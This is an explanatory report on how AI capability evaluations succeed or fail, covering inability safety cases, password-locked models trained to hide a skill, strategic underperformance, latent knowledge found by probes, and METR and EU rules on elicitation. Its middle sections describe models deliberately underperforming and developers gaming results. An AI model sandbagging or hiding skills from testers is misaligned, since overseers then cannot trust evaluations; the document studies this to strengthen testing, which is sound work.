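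All of these models are from 2025. The closest evidence about current models is GPT-6 Astra's almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in the harness that preserved its reasoning. Players have to discover the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, whereas Apple explained the rules to the models it tested. But players also see the result of each move before choosing the next, so the score doesn't show how many disks Astra could manage in one unbroken answer.

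Apple's results still show that reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable at writing out long solutions within their token limits, even when they were given the method. The failures on impossible river crossings are not evidence of a missing capability. The Tower of Hanoi failures also don't establish a fixed limit on what people can do with language models, because people got past the point of failure by using a small model in a different way.

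### Nested grammar

Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested language models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Here "are" has to agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man", although the plural "cabinets" comes just before "holds". Their 2021 paper, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, reports that on the hardest sentences the models preferred the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time.

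The human participants had received training for this test, but the models hadn't. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, and large models then did at least as well as the participants, despite still having had much less preparation.

He then looked again at the data from the human experiment. People may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. If so, their overall scores partly reflect what they learned during the experiment, and a fair comparison with an unprompted model would use people's first few answers.

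The examples in the prompt could have taught the models a trick for this kind of sentence instead of revealing a grasp of grammar they already had. The people's training could have done the same, so the objection applies equally to both scores. The possibility still matters to someone who wants to know how a model handles a nested sentence in ordinary text. Lampinen accepts that the right test depends on the purpose. A researcher who uses a model as a theory of how the mind processes language may have good reason to test it without preparation, whereas someone asking what a general-purpose model can do should give it a suitable prompt.

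His models were also trained on far more text than any person could read, so their scores don't show that they learned grammar as people do. Daniel Hardt's later paper, *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025), found that GPT-4 was accurate with three or four levels of nesting, which people find extremely hard, while the weaker models Hardt tested did much worse. The original tests may have correctly described the models they covered when used without a prompt, but they couldn't support a conclusion about language models in general.

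### From one model to "AI"

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often researchers take that step. They searched a large database for papers from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 that test language models on practical tasks, many of them in medicine. They used a language model to extract the details from the abstracts and coded a sample themselves to check its output.

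They compared each paper's main model with the best one available when the test took place, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (GPT-5 is set at 150). The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

That figure comes from 12,668 papers, and for most of them Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess the date of the test, usually by assuming that it took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller in these papers because researchers who report the date are more careful to use recent models, or because many of the other tests took place earlier than assumed, when the best models were weaker. Either way, the typical paper lags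 behind, but by an uncertain amount.

One estimate is that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In a hypothetical example from the same source, a study tests only GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning, tools or web search, but its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably believe that no model can do it.

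Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best than papers with positive ones, but couldn't establish this. Testing older models is still a bigger problem for negative conclusions, because a better model can usually do what an old one can, but an old model's failure is much weaker evidence that its successors will fail.

But they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the tests, and a newer model might fail them too. The lag is a reason to repeat a negative finding before relying on it for current models, but it isn't evidence against the finding about the model tested.

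They propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items for researchers to report, including the exact model version, the test date, the prompting method, the reasoning setting and any tools. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% give the test date. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% report whether it was on. Researchers can use a completed checklist to decide which settings to change in a new test, but not to determine whether another setting would have changed the original result.

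### What a claimant has to disclose

People who report a feat have a similar duty to describe their conditions, because outsiders can't match conditions they don't know about. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many claims about discoveries by language models can't be refuted as they stand. He wants claimants to publish the complete transcript of their work with the model, the training code, the training data in searchable form, and the model itself. He also says readers need to know about every attempt, including the failures, and what the same researchers could have achieved without AI.

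How much an outsider's failure shows depends largely on the number of attempts. Suppose a company announces that its model solved a hard problem, and the model succeeded once in 500 attempts. Outsiders who make 20 attempts at the same success rate have a 96% chance of seeing only failures. If the company reports all 500 attempts, readers can see that 20 failures are weak evidence against the claim. If it reports only the success, outsiders may wrongly conclude that the claim is false, and the company can dismiss any number of failures by saying that the outsiders should have kept trying.

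A transcript can show whether the claimant supplied the crucial idea in a prompt. Mossel discusses a 2025 study in which the mathematician Terence Tao and researchers at Google DeepMind applied an AI system called AlphaEvolve to 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems and the limited time, but objects that they didn't publish the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing they used. He also notes that companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may not be able to repeat its result. Keeping the tested version available would solve this without requiring a company to publish its training data.

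Late disclosure helped prolong the chip dispute. Markov (2024) complains in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the *Nature* paper left out important steps and most of the inputs. Google published the code in 2022 but did not publish a pre-trained version until August 2024, more than three years after the paper. Critics have the same duty to disclose, but Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the design files behind some of the 2023 results and never got them. For the later study, the critics published their designs and scripts, and other researchers have since reproduced the simulated annealing results.

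Some claims don't require everything on Mossel's list. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, Singal describes how, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Other people ran the check, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library said they had full confidence in the proof. When a critic claimed to have found a serious flaw, mathematicians could compare her objection with the code instead of taking either side's word.

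Checking the proof did not require a transcript. But Alpöge gave Claude more credit than he gave himself, and the code can't show who contributed what. If other mathematicians tried to get such a proof from Claude and failed, they could learn little from their failure without knowing what Alpöge had told Claude and how often it had failed for him.

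## The argument from failed elicitation to inability

When outsiders can't get a model to repeat a reported feat, they usually conclude only that the report is doubtful. A developer who can't get a model to do something dangerous may draw the stronger conclusion that it can't do it, and release the model on those grounds.

Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) compare the kinds of argument a developer might use to reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. He may be an infant, in jail or honest, or the head of the security service may have vouched for the diamond's safety. The inability argument corresponds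 to the infant, and it has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction on it.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. They say that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments, often without spelling them out. The two versions differ in their details, but both come down to something like this:

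1. The test tasks are no harder than the dangerous task.
2. The testers' elicitation drew out nearly everything the model can do.
3. Later users will not do better than the testers by more than a stated margin.
4. The model failed the test tasks by more than that margin.
5. Therefore, the model cannot do the dangerous task.

As an invented example, suppose the dangerous task requires the ability to score at least 60 out of 100 on the test, and the model scores 20. The testers think they may have missed up to 10 points and that later users may gain another 15. The model could then reach at most 45, below the required 60, so the argument succeeds. If the testers had actually missed 30 points, the model could reach 65 and might be dangerous, even though they had recorded its score correctly.

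The argument also requires all of its premises to be true. Goemans and colleagues point out that their template treats each claim as either true or false, whereas a developer will be more confident of some than of others. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. If one of them is false, the model may still be harmless, but this argument wouldn't show it.

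### Tasks that stand in for the dangerous one

Testers can't safely ask a model to build a biological weapon, so they give it proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that call for similar skills. Clymer and colleagues suggest a set of questions about weapon development, with 50% as the threshold for concern. To test whether a model could support itself on the internet, they suggest asking it to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

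Failure on a proxy task shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if that capability requires the skill the proxy tests. A model that can't open a Mechanical Turk account might earn money in some other way. An easier version of the dangerous task is a more reliable test, because a model that can't find a flaw in a small, simple program is unlikely to find one in the software that runs a power station.

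As an example, Goemans and colleagues consider the risk that an AI system could make someone with little technical skill as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical national infrastructure. As proxies for real attacks, they use two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player proves that an attack has worked by retrieving hidden text. One set tests whether the player can find weaknesses, and the other tests whether they can exploit them. To choose the pass mark, the developer needs to know how novices and apprentices score with only internet search to help them. The developer starts with the simplest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

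The paper also lists objections to its own template. Testers may choose tasks the model does badly on, because their company wants to release it. Scores on separate exercises may not show what the model could do by combining the skills. Volunteers who set the human baseline may be less determined than real attackers. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know that a task is missing. Outside reviewers can help choose tasks, and government specialists can help with the secret methods, but neither can list kinds of attack nobody has thought of.

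Goemans and colleagues recommend watching for those new attacks after release and being ready to take the model offline. This is sensible, but it replaces the argument from inability with a claim that the developer can notice an attack and stop it in time. That claim is much weaker for a model that people can download, because they will still have their copies after it is taken offline.

The premise that the model failed can also be wrong. A grader may have missed a success, and a model with a fairly high success rate can still fail a few times in a row. Goemans and colleagues therefore want independent reviewers to see the results and the transcripts of individual runs. Reviewers can find mistakes in a transcript, but they will find it much harder to spot evidence of a skill that the model never showed.

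### Hiding a skill to see whether testers can recover it

To check whether their elicitation works, testers need a positive control, in this case a model that has a skill but doesn't normally show it. Researchers know of few natural examples, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the results with the model's score when given the password.

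They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the skill itself. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but putting a French dictionary in the prompt is not.

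The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. The table shows how much of the hidden skill different kinds of training recovered.

| What the testers used for training | How much of the hidden skill they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good solutions to programming or mathematics problems | Nearly all. One solution was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 were not much better than four |
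| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Nearly all, but they needed a few hundred |
| Good explanations of faults in code | A large part, quickly, but well short of the score with the password |
| Solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B | Some. The scores passed Llama 7B's own, but were often far below the score with the password |
| No solutions, only a mark for each answer the model gave | Most of it in programming and explaining faults, but much less in mathematics |

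The explanations of faults probably fell short because the model's hidden skill was better than the examples. When the researchers used examples as good as the model's own output with the password, they recovered almost all of the hidden skill on every task. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by training it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say their Llama 7B results weaken the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

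Training with marks alone is a form of reinforcement learning. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This works only if some of the answers are good. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model whose answers were so bad that there was little to reward. When the locked model imitated one that produced random tokens, the training recovered nothing. A tester in that position would see failure before and after training, even though the model had the skill throughout.

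Training on one subject usually recovered hidden skill in others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on problems that the researchers hadn't locked did little to recover the hidden skills. Testers therefore seem to need some examples from the area where the model is underperforming, but they don't need an example of every dangerous task.

A skill that was recently hidden by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. To check this, the researchers also trained very small models from scratch with the password in place. These models needed two to four times as many examples, which was still few. The experiments are good evidence that a few suitable examples can bring out a skill that prompting does not. They are weaker evidence about skills that no prompt has ever brought out, because the researchers knew which skill they were looking for and had trained the models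 to be good at it.

### When training removes underperformance

A model may do worse than it could because it refuses harmful requests, writes what a typical person would write, or strategically holds back. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, fine-tuning should correct this underperformance if the training tasks include the kind on which the model underperforms, better performance earns a better score in training, and training finds the improvement.

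General training usually covers refusals, because a model that refuses harmful requests does so on many tasks, and developers can include some of them in training. Narrower kinds of underperformance are easier to miss. If a tester has only ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, the training tasks may not include the kind that matters.

Scoring depends on people who can either demonstrate good performance or recognise it. They can do this for models somewhat better than themselves, since a person can spend a week preparing an example of something a model does in five minutes. This becomes difficult when the model's best method differs from how humans work. Redwood Research notes that on METR's AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might check less often and do worse.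 Testers should therefore also keep the scores from before the training and use whichever are higher.

Even with good scoring, training may not produce the improvement. Demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few. A model might also have an ability it wasn't directly trained for, such as learning from a month of experience when its training covered only days, and more training may be a poor way to bring it out.

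Redwood Research expects training that does reach strategic underperformance to remove it fairly easily, because holding back is a simple habit, and a few examples are enough to remove refusal, another simple habit. But it calls the effectiveness of elicitation in general "a messy empirical question". Experiments like those with passwords help to answer this question, but they can only show that a method recovers performance up to a level somebody has already seen. If a model has a skill that nobody has got it to show, testers have no known score to compare with.

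The kind of training also affects how much a failure shows. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after training on demonstrations as strong evidence that a model can't do a task, at least by the methods demonstrated. They give less weight to failure after reinforcement learning, because that training can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform. That judgment doesn't carry over to later models, so a developer needs new evidence to make the same claim about them. Goemans and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's results fit the trend of earlier models in the same family. A good fit is mildly reassuring, but some skills improve so unevenly that there is no clear trend to compare with.

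### Right answers that a model never gives

Sampling many answers doesn't close the elicitation gap either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who makes a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong.

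They then looked for signs that a model had more information than its answers showed. They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A model can rank answers in several ways, such as by how likely it is to write each one or by how strongly it agrees, when asked, that each is true. The researchers called these external measures. Their internal measure was a probe, a simple program they had trained on other questions. The probe reads the numbers inside the model as the model processes a question and an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right.

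One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of about 76%. The candidate answers were two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, its judgments of whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

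The probe did better than every external measure for all three models and all four types of question. Its average advantage over the best external measure was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't given a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases may be luck, since a right answer can easily rank first by chance if the model produced only a few different wrong ones. But luck wouldn't explain why the probe did better in all twelve comparisons.

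A thousand failures show that a model's success rate at writing the answer is below about 0.3%, but the model may still have the information. Whether it has the capability depends on the task, because recalling a name is a different task from choosing it from a list, which people also find easier.

This matters to a safety case because users may be able to change the task from producing an answer to choosing one. Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers raised the average score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, the score rose to 32.0%. Someone who knew nothing couldn't add the right answer, but someone with several candidate answers from another source and access to the model's internal activations might use the model to choose between them. A test that only requires the model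 to produce the answer would miss this use. The study covers only small models and four types of fact, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for current models or for practical skills.

### The margin for later users

Testers stand in for everyone who will use the model later, and Redwood Research compares the two groups by labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. They can't match the combined labour and skill of everyone who works on open-source AI, but they can read what those people publish. If a developer keeps the model on its own servers, its testers can try each new method as it comes out, and the developer can withdraw the model if the results are worrying.

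A developer who publishes a model can't do this, and has to predict how much better people will become at using it. Past gains suggest the margin should be large. Meta's score was 5% on a security test where Project Zero later reached 100%. If a developer had relied on Meta's score and allowed for later users to triple it, the safety case would have assumed a maximum of 15%.

Some users may also have better materials than the testers. A government might have a private collection of software flaws, for example, and Goemans and colleagues note that better examples can make fine-tuning more effective. They suggest setting the thresholds low enough that some improvement by later users wouldn't make the model dangerous. The model may also change. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that keeps learning after release and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, works out steps it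 couldn't before. They therefore limit the argument to a stated period, after which somebody has to assess the model again.

To measure the margin, they recommend testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can do only the simplest version is some distance from being dangerous, but testing it only on a hard task that it always fails wouldn't show how far. They give GPT-2, an older and much weaker model than GPT-3, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever people do with it.

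The margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be strong for weak models, but expect them to fail for any system able to automate half of all cognitive work, because it would probably also have some of the dangerous skills. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that developers will rely on inability at first and on other arguments later. The most similar alternative is control, which corresponds to the robber in jail. The developer accepts that the model could do harm if unrestricted, but argues that neither users nor the model can get past the safeguards. The evidence is again that testers tried and failed, so the developer still has to show that the testers tried as well as anyone else would.

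### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Training can also mislead testers into thinking a model already had a skill. If a model fails every problem on a test but succeeds after training on 500 worked examples, the training may have either revealed the skill or taught it.

Scores alone don't show whether a model lacked a skill or had a latent one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that models in both cases may do equally badly at the start and improve with more examples. It proposes measuring, in bits, how much information about the task the training stores in the model. Bringing out a latent skill may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources might be able to do it.

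A simpler clue is the number of examples needed to restore a skill. One solution to a programming problem can't contain everything a model needs to solve thousands of others, so when a single example restores most of a model's programming skill, the model must already have had that skill. This inference works only for complicated skills. Redwood Research warns that even GPT-2 could probably learn a very simple trick from direct training, so quick success on a simple task proves little about what the model could do before.

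Success on tasks outside the training is better evidence that the model already had the capability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on one area, its performance usually recovered in others too, and worked examples in one area are unlikely to teach much about a very different one. Testers therefore have a reason to keep the training tasks unlike the final test. But Redwood Research notes that training on different tasks may fail to remove underperformance on the tasks that matter. The test could then miss a capability the model has.

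Testers can also give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill. The password experiments include a similar comparison. To create the weak answers for programming, the researchers had trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on the strong model's solutions to about 380 problems, and it remained much weaker than the strong model. Since hundreds of solutions didn't make Pythia-1B a good programmer, it is hard to believe that four taught the locked model to program. However, Pythia-1B has far fewer parameters and may learn more slowly, so a model of the same size as the locked one that had never seen any programming would be a better control.

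The quality of the training examples can also help show whether a model already had a skill. After training on Llama 7B's solutions, the locked models did better than Llama 7B, so at least part of their skill must have come from somewhere else. On two of the four main tasks, their scores rose slightly even after training on answers from the weak model they were already imitating.

Confusing teaching a capability with revealing it does little harm to a safety case if the model still fails after training, because the training made the test easier to pass. If the model succeeds after training on a few examples, the distinction may not matter much for users who can fine-tune it, since they could do the same with little effort. It matters more for users who can only write prompts.

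If someone today fine-tunes an old model on 50,000 examples and gets it to do something that people in 2020 said it couldn't do, this doesn't show that those people were wrong about the model they had. To show that, the tester would need to find a prompt that works on the original model, or at least get the same result with very few examples.

### Who has to prove what

Since no premise of the inability argument is certain, it matters who has to supply the evidence. In AI safety, people often expect the developer to supply it. Clymer and colleagues cite researchers who want developers to show that their systems are safe, and a 2024 California bill under which developers would make a "positive safety determination" that rules out hazardous capabilities. On this view, a developer who hasn't tested a model properly should treat it as though it might be dangerous.

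Some critics of AI put the burden of proof on those who claim that a model has an ability. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue that people are quick to see intelligence where there is none, so a model's success on a test may be weak evidence of what it understands. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines what he takes to be the rule behind such arguments, namely that behaviour is no evidence of a general mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent.

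A crude version of the rule would say that success never counts for an ability but failure always counts against it. Rushing rejects this because a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have after the test:

P(able) = P(able | pass) × P(pass) + P(able | fail) × P(fail)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability and a 40% chance that it will pass a test of that ability. If a failure would lower their estimate to 10%, then a success must raise it to 60%. Someone who would lower their estimate after a failure but not raise it after a success expects the test to lower it on average, so they should have lowered it already.

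Rushing thinks the critics hold a less crude version, on which behaviour is uninformative by itself but becomes informative once we know whether the model has some further feature, such as a connection between its words and things in the world. He shows that this rule, together with assumptions the critics seem to accept, implies that failing a test makes the feature more likely to be present. For example, we would have to become more confident that a dustbin connects words with the world after it failed to answer our questions.

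The critics could say instead that success is very weak evidence. Rushing replies that the expected rise from success must still equal the expected fall from failure. If a success raises an estimate by 1 percentage point and a failure lowers it by 19, the person must have thought there was a 95% chance of success. He finds this implausible because it makes sophisticated behaviour commonplace. For some tests, though, it is reasonable. Nearly every modern language model can write a grammatical paragraph, so success shows very little, while failure would be a bad sign. The critics can therefore treat success as very weak evidence on easy tests like that one, but not on tests they expect most models to fail.

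The same equation applies to a cautious safety tester who presumes that a model is capable and blames every failure on poor elicitation. This tester treats failure as no evidence, so to be consistent they would have to ignore successes too, and they would have no reason to run the test. The developer may still have to provide the evidence of inability, and that evidence may have to be very strong, but a failure in a good test is some evidence that the model lacks the capability.

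How strong the argument has to be depends on what would happen if its conclusion were wrong. A 5% chance that a model has an undetected ability to write good limericks is no reason to delay its release, but a 5% chance that it can help someone build a weapon might be. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators tolerate only lower probabilities for worse outcomes. They also suggest that outside experts prepare a "risk case" against each safety case, an idea they take partly from an inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft. These experts would have no reason to hope that the capability was absent, and they would look for the success that the developer's testers had failed to find.

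## What conditions an evaluation must match

Experts looking for a success that a developer's testers missed can always ask for another month or a better harness, but whether they need either depends on the claim they are checking.

### Matched to what?

Suppose a company reports that in March its model found a flaw in a program on the first try, through the ordinary chat website and without tools. Critics get the March version, give it the same prompt on the same website, and fail 200 times. The model's success rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5%, so a first-try success would have taken unusual luck, and the report is hard to believe.

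The same 200 failures are weak evidence about whether a criminal could use the model to find such flaws, because a criminal would let the model run the program and watch what happens, which the website doesn't allow. The failures are almost useless as evidence that the model can't find such flaws at all, because that claim covers every tool, every prompt and perhaps further training.

A test of a past feat should match the original conditions, and a test for misuse should match the abilities of the most able person likely to try it. A claim about what a model can do in general requires testing under the best conditions anyone can supply. Nobody knows what those are, so a tester can only name the best methods known on a given date.

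What counts as a matched test also depends on whether the attempt failed or succeeded. A failure counts against a capability only if the test conditions were at least as favourable as those in the claim. A success supports a report of a past feat only if the test conditions were no more favourable, and the pilots who flew back to LaGuardia had the advantage of being briefed. Testers should therefore try to reproduce the original conditions when they check an old report, and provide favourable conditions when they look for a dangerous capability.

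### The conditions in turn

Most mismatches make a model look less able than it is, but nearly all can also make it look more able. Many of the checks below come from METR's elicitation guidelines.

Testing a weaker version of a model, or the right version with its reasoning setting turned down, makes failure more likely. Testing an unreleased version that is stronger than the public one makes failure less likely. METR tells testers who have several versions to run them all and use the best, or to justify choosing only some. A tester can check whether the model changed during the test by asking it the same fifty questions on the first and last days.

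The task may be harder for the model than for the people who did it before. METR's examples include a website that blocks anything behaving like a bot, a software library that has since disappeared, and information that people used without noticing but the model never received. The best check is for a person to do the task with only what the model gets. A task can also be too easy if the solution was in the model's training data. METR wants testers to have specific evidence of this, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution, before they discard a high score.

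A poor harness lowers a model's score, while hints about the task in the harness raise it. METR says a harness should at least give the model room to reason, a command line whose output it can see, and some way of managing a long task. Testers can often detect a poor harness by including tasks of every difficulty. Success should fall from nearly certain on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. If a model often fails the easy ones, there may well be a problem with its harness or prompt, which a test with only hard tasks can't reveal.

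A model also scores lower if it gets too few tokens or attempts. The tester should count how many runs hit the limit and tell the model the limit in advance, because otherwise it may choose a method that would work but not within that limit. Extra attempts can inflate the score if the harness gives the model feedback that users won't have.

An inexperienced tester gets less out of a model, and an expert who guides it may supply part of the answer. The most direct check on the testers is to let another team try. METR also suggests later comparing the testers' forecast of what the model would do with what it did. This comes too late to change their original decision, but it shows how far to trust their next forecast. An easier check is to look at the score on practice tasks. If it was still rising in the last week of practice, the testers stopped too soon. If it is much higher than the score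 on the final test, they may have fitted their methods to the practice tasks, and a less specialised harness might do better.

A model can fail because it refuses, stops halfway and suggests that someone else finish, or wrongly says that it can't use the internet. Such failures should count when the claim is about a product with its safeguards on, but not when it is about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. To test the second claim, testers should use a version trained not to refuse. Checking whether a model is holding back takes further steps, such as training it on good examples. A developer who wants to release a model might also discard some of its best runs as faulty. If the score is much lower after such corrections, METR regards that as evidence of gaming, since fixing faults should raise the score.

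The standard of success matters because grading can be so strict that it misses successes or so lax that it passes failures. Before the test, the tester can submit one solution known to be right and several known to be wrong. Afterwards, people should regrade a sample of both the failures and the successes. Erratic scores are a warning that the test may be faulty. METR gives the example of a model that gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task. The instructions may have two reasonable readings, the software may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn a high mark.

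The effects of small mismatches in the same direction multiply. If a weak harness, a tight budget and a clumsy prompt each halve a model's success rate, a rate of 8% becomes 1%. At 8%, fifty trials would almost certainly produce a success, but at 1% there is a 61% chance of none.

### Finding the step that fails

Even in a well-matched test, the testers may not know why the model failed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* uses causal task decomposition to look for the step responsible. The researchers draw a diagram of which steps depend on which, then test the model with correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier steps. They tested 12 models that process both images and text on 10 tasks, which they divided into 46 steps.

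| Kind of step | Success without help | Success with correct answers to earlier steps | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 72% | 54% |

The models did worst at reasoning when unaided, but when given correct answers to the earlier steps, they did better at reasoning than at spatial or temporal steps. Someone who saw only the unaided scores could easily have concluded that the models reason badly, even though more than half of the reasoning errors began earlier in the task.

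The researchers also measure how much each earlier step matters to the final result. If a model succeeds in a proportion p₀ of cases without help, and p₁ when it gets the correct answer to one earlier step, that step's sufficiency score is

S = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

and zero if the help made things worse. In one task, supplying a single step raised the success rate from 27% to 65%. S is then 0.38/0.73, or 0.52, which means that about half of the failures went away. A separate necessity score starts with every earlier step supplied, takes one away, and measures what share of the successes disappears.

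Supplying the single most useful step gave 84% of the improvement from supplying them all. That step was often not the model's weakest. On tasks with many interdependent steps, supplying the most useful step gave 76% of the full improvement, while supplying the weakest gave only 36%. A tester who fixes the most obvious weakness and sees little change may therefore wrongly conclude that the earlier steps weren't the problem.

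Ten of the 12 models also did slightly better at reasoning when the supplied answers were wrong, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the problem laid out in steps. The comparison between right and wrong answers isn't quite even, because the researchers drew some of the correct answers on the image but gave the wrong ones only as text.

The relevant success rate depends on who will use the model. A novice who can't do the early steps will succeed at roughly the model's unaided rate. An expert who can do those steps and needs help only with the last one will succeed at a rate closer to the model's assisted rate. A failure by the unaided model is therefore better evidence about what novices could do with it than about what experts could do.

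### Testing a model from the past

None of these checks is possible on a model that no longer exists. Developers retire old models, and testing one requires its weights (its parameters) and software that can run them. A newer model with the same name is not a substitute. Without the weights, only old transcripts and scores remain, which show what the model did for the people who used it at the time.

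If a model's weights survive, a new test can measure what users could have got it to do in, say, 2020, or what it can do with the best methods known today. These are easy to confuse, but a 2020 model solving a problem in a modern harness doesn't show that anyone could have got the solution from it in 2020.

To find out what was possible in 2020, a tester has to use the prompts, tools and budgets of that time. The tester can't forget what people have learned since, so it would be safest to take the prompts from sources published before the date in question.

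A failure with modern methods is easier to interpret. If those methods work at least as well on the old model as the old methods did, the failure makes it more likely that the model also lacked the capability in 2020. But they may work less well, since a harness designed for a new model may produce more text than fits in an old model's context window. A success with modern methods can also mislead, because it may come mostly from a newer model if the harness uses one to make the plan or the tester trains the old model on a newer one's answers.

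Old models matter for safety decisions as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that would let a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a small pool. Anthropic's example of a baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A direct trial against that baseline would need a comparison group using those models, which is possible only if somebody has kept them.

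### What the rules require

The European Union has detailed guidance on whose effort a test must match. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced models, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out one way to meet them in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and its safety and security chapter concerns only a few companies. The chairs say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

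Developers who sign the Code agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which must go beyond best practice. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. They must also match the conditions they expect in ordinary use, such as the harness and tools.

The Code compares some of the hackers who might steal a model to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such figures for those misusers. Each developer writes its own misuse scenarios, so a developer whose scenarios include only amateurs has to match less capable misusers in its evaluations, although the state-of-the-art requirement still applies.

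Testers also need suitable resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, these include access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. These requirements apply to the full assessment before release but not to quick automated tests during development, so failures in the quick tests are weaker evidence that a capability is absent.

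Developers must add a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and later improvements, but the Code leaves its size to them. They report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and which foreseeable changes would undermine their argument that the risks are acceptable. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a grader had wrongly failed one run in 20, five random runs would include such a mistake only 23% of the time.

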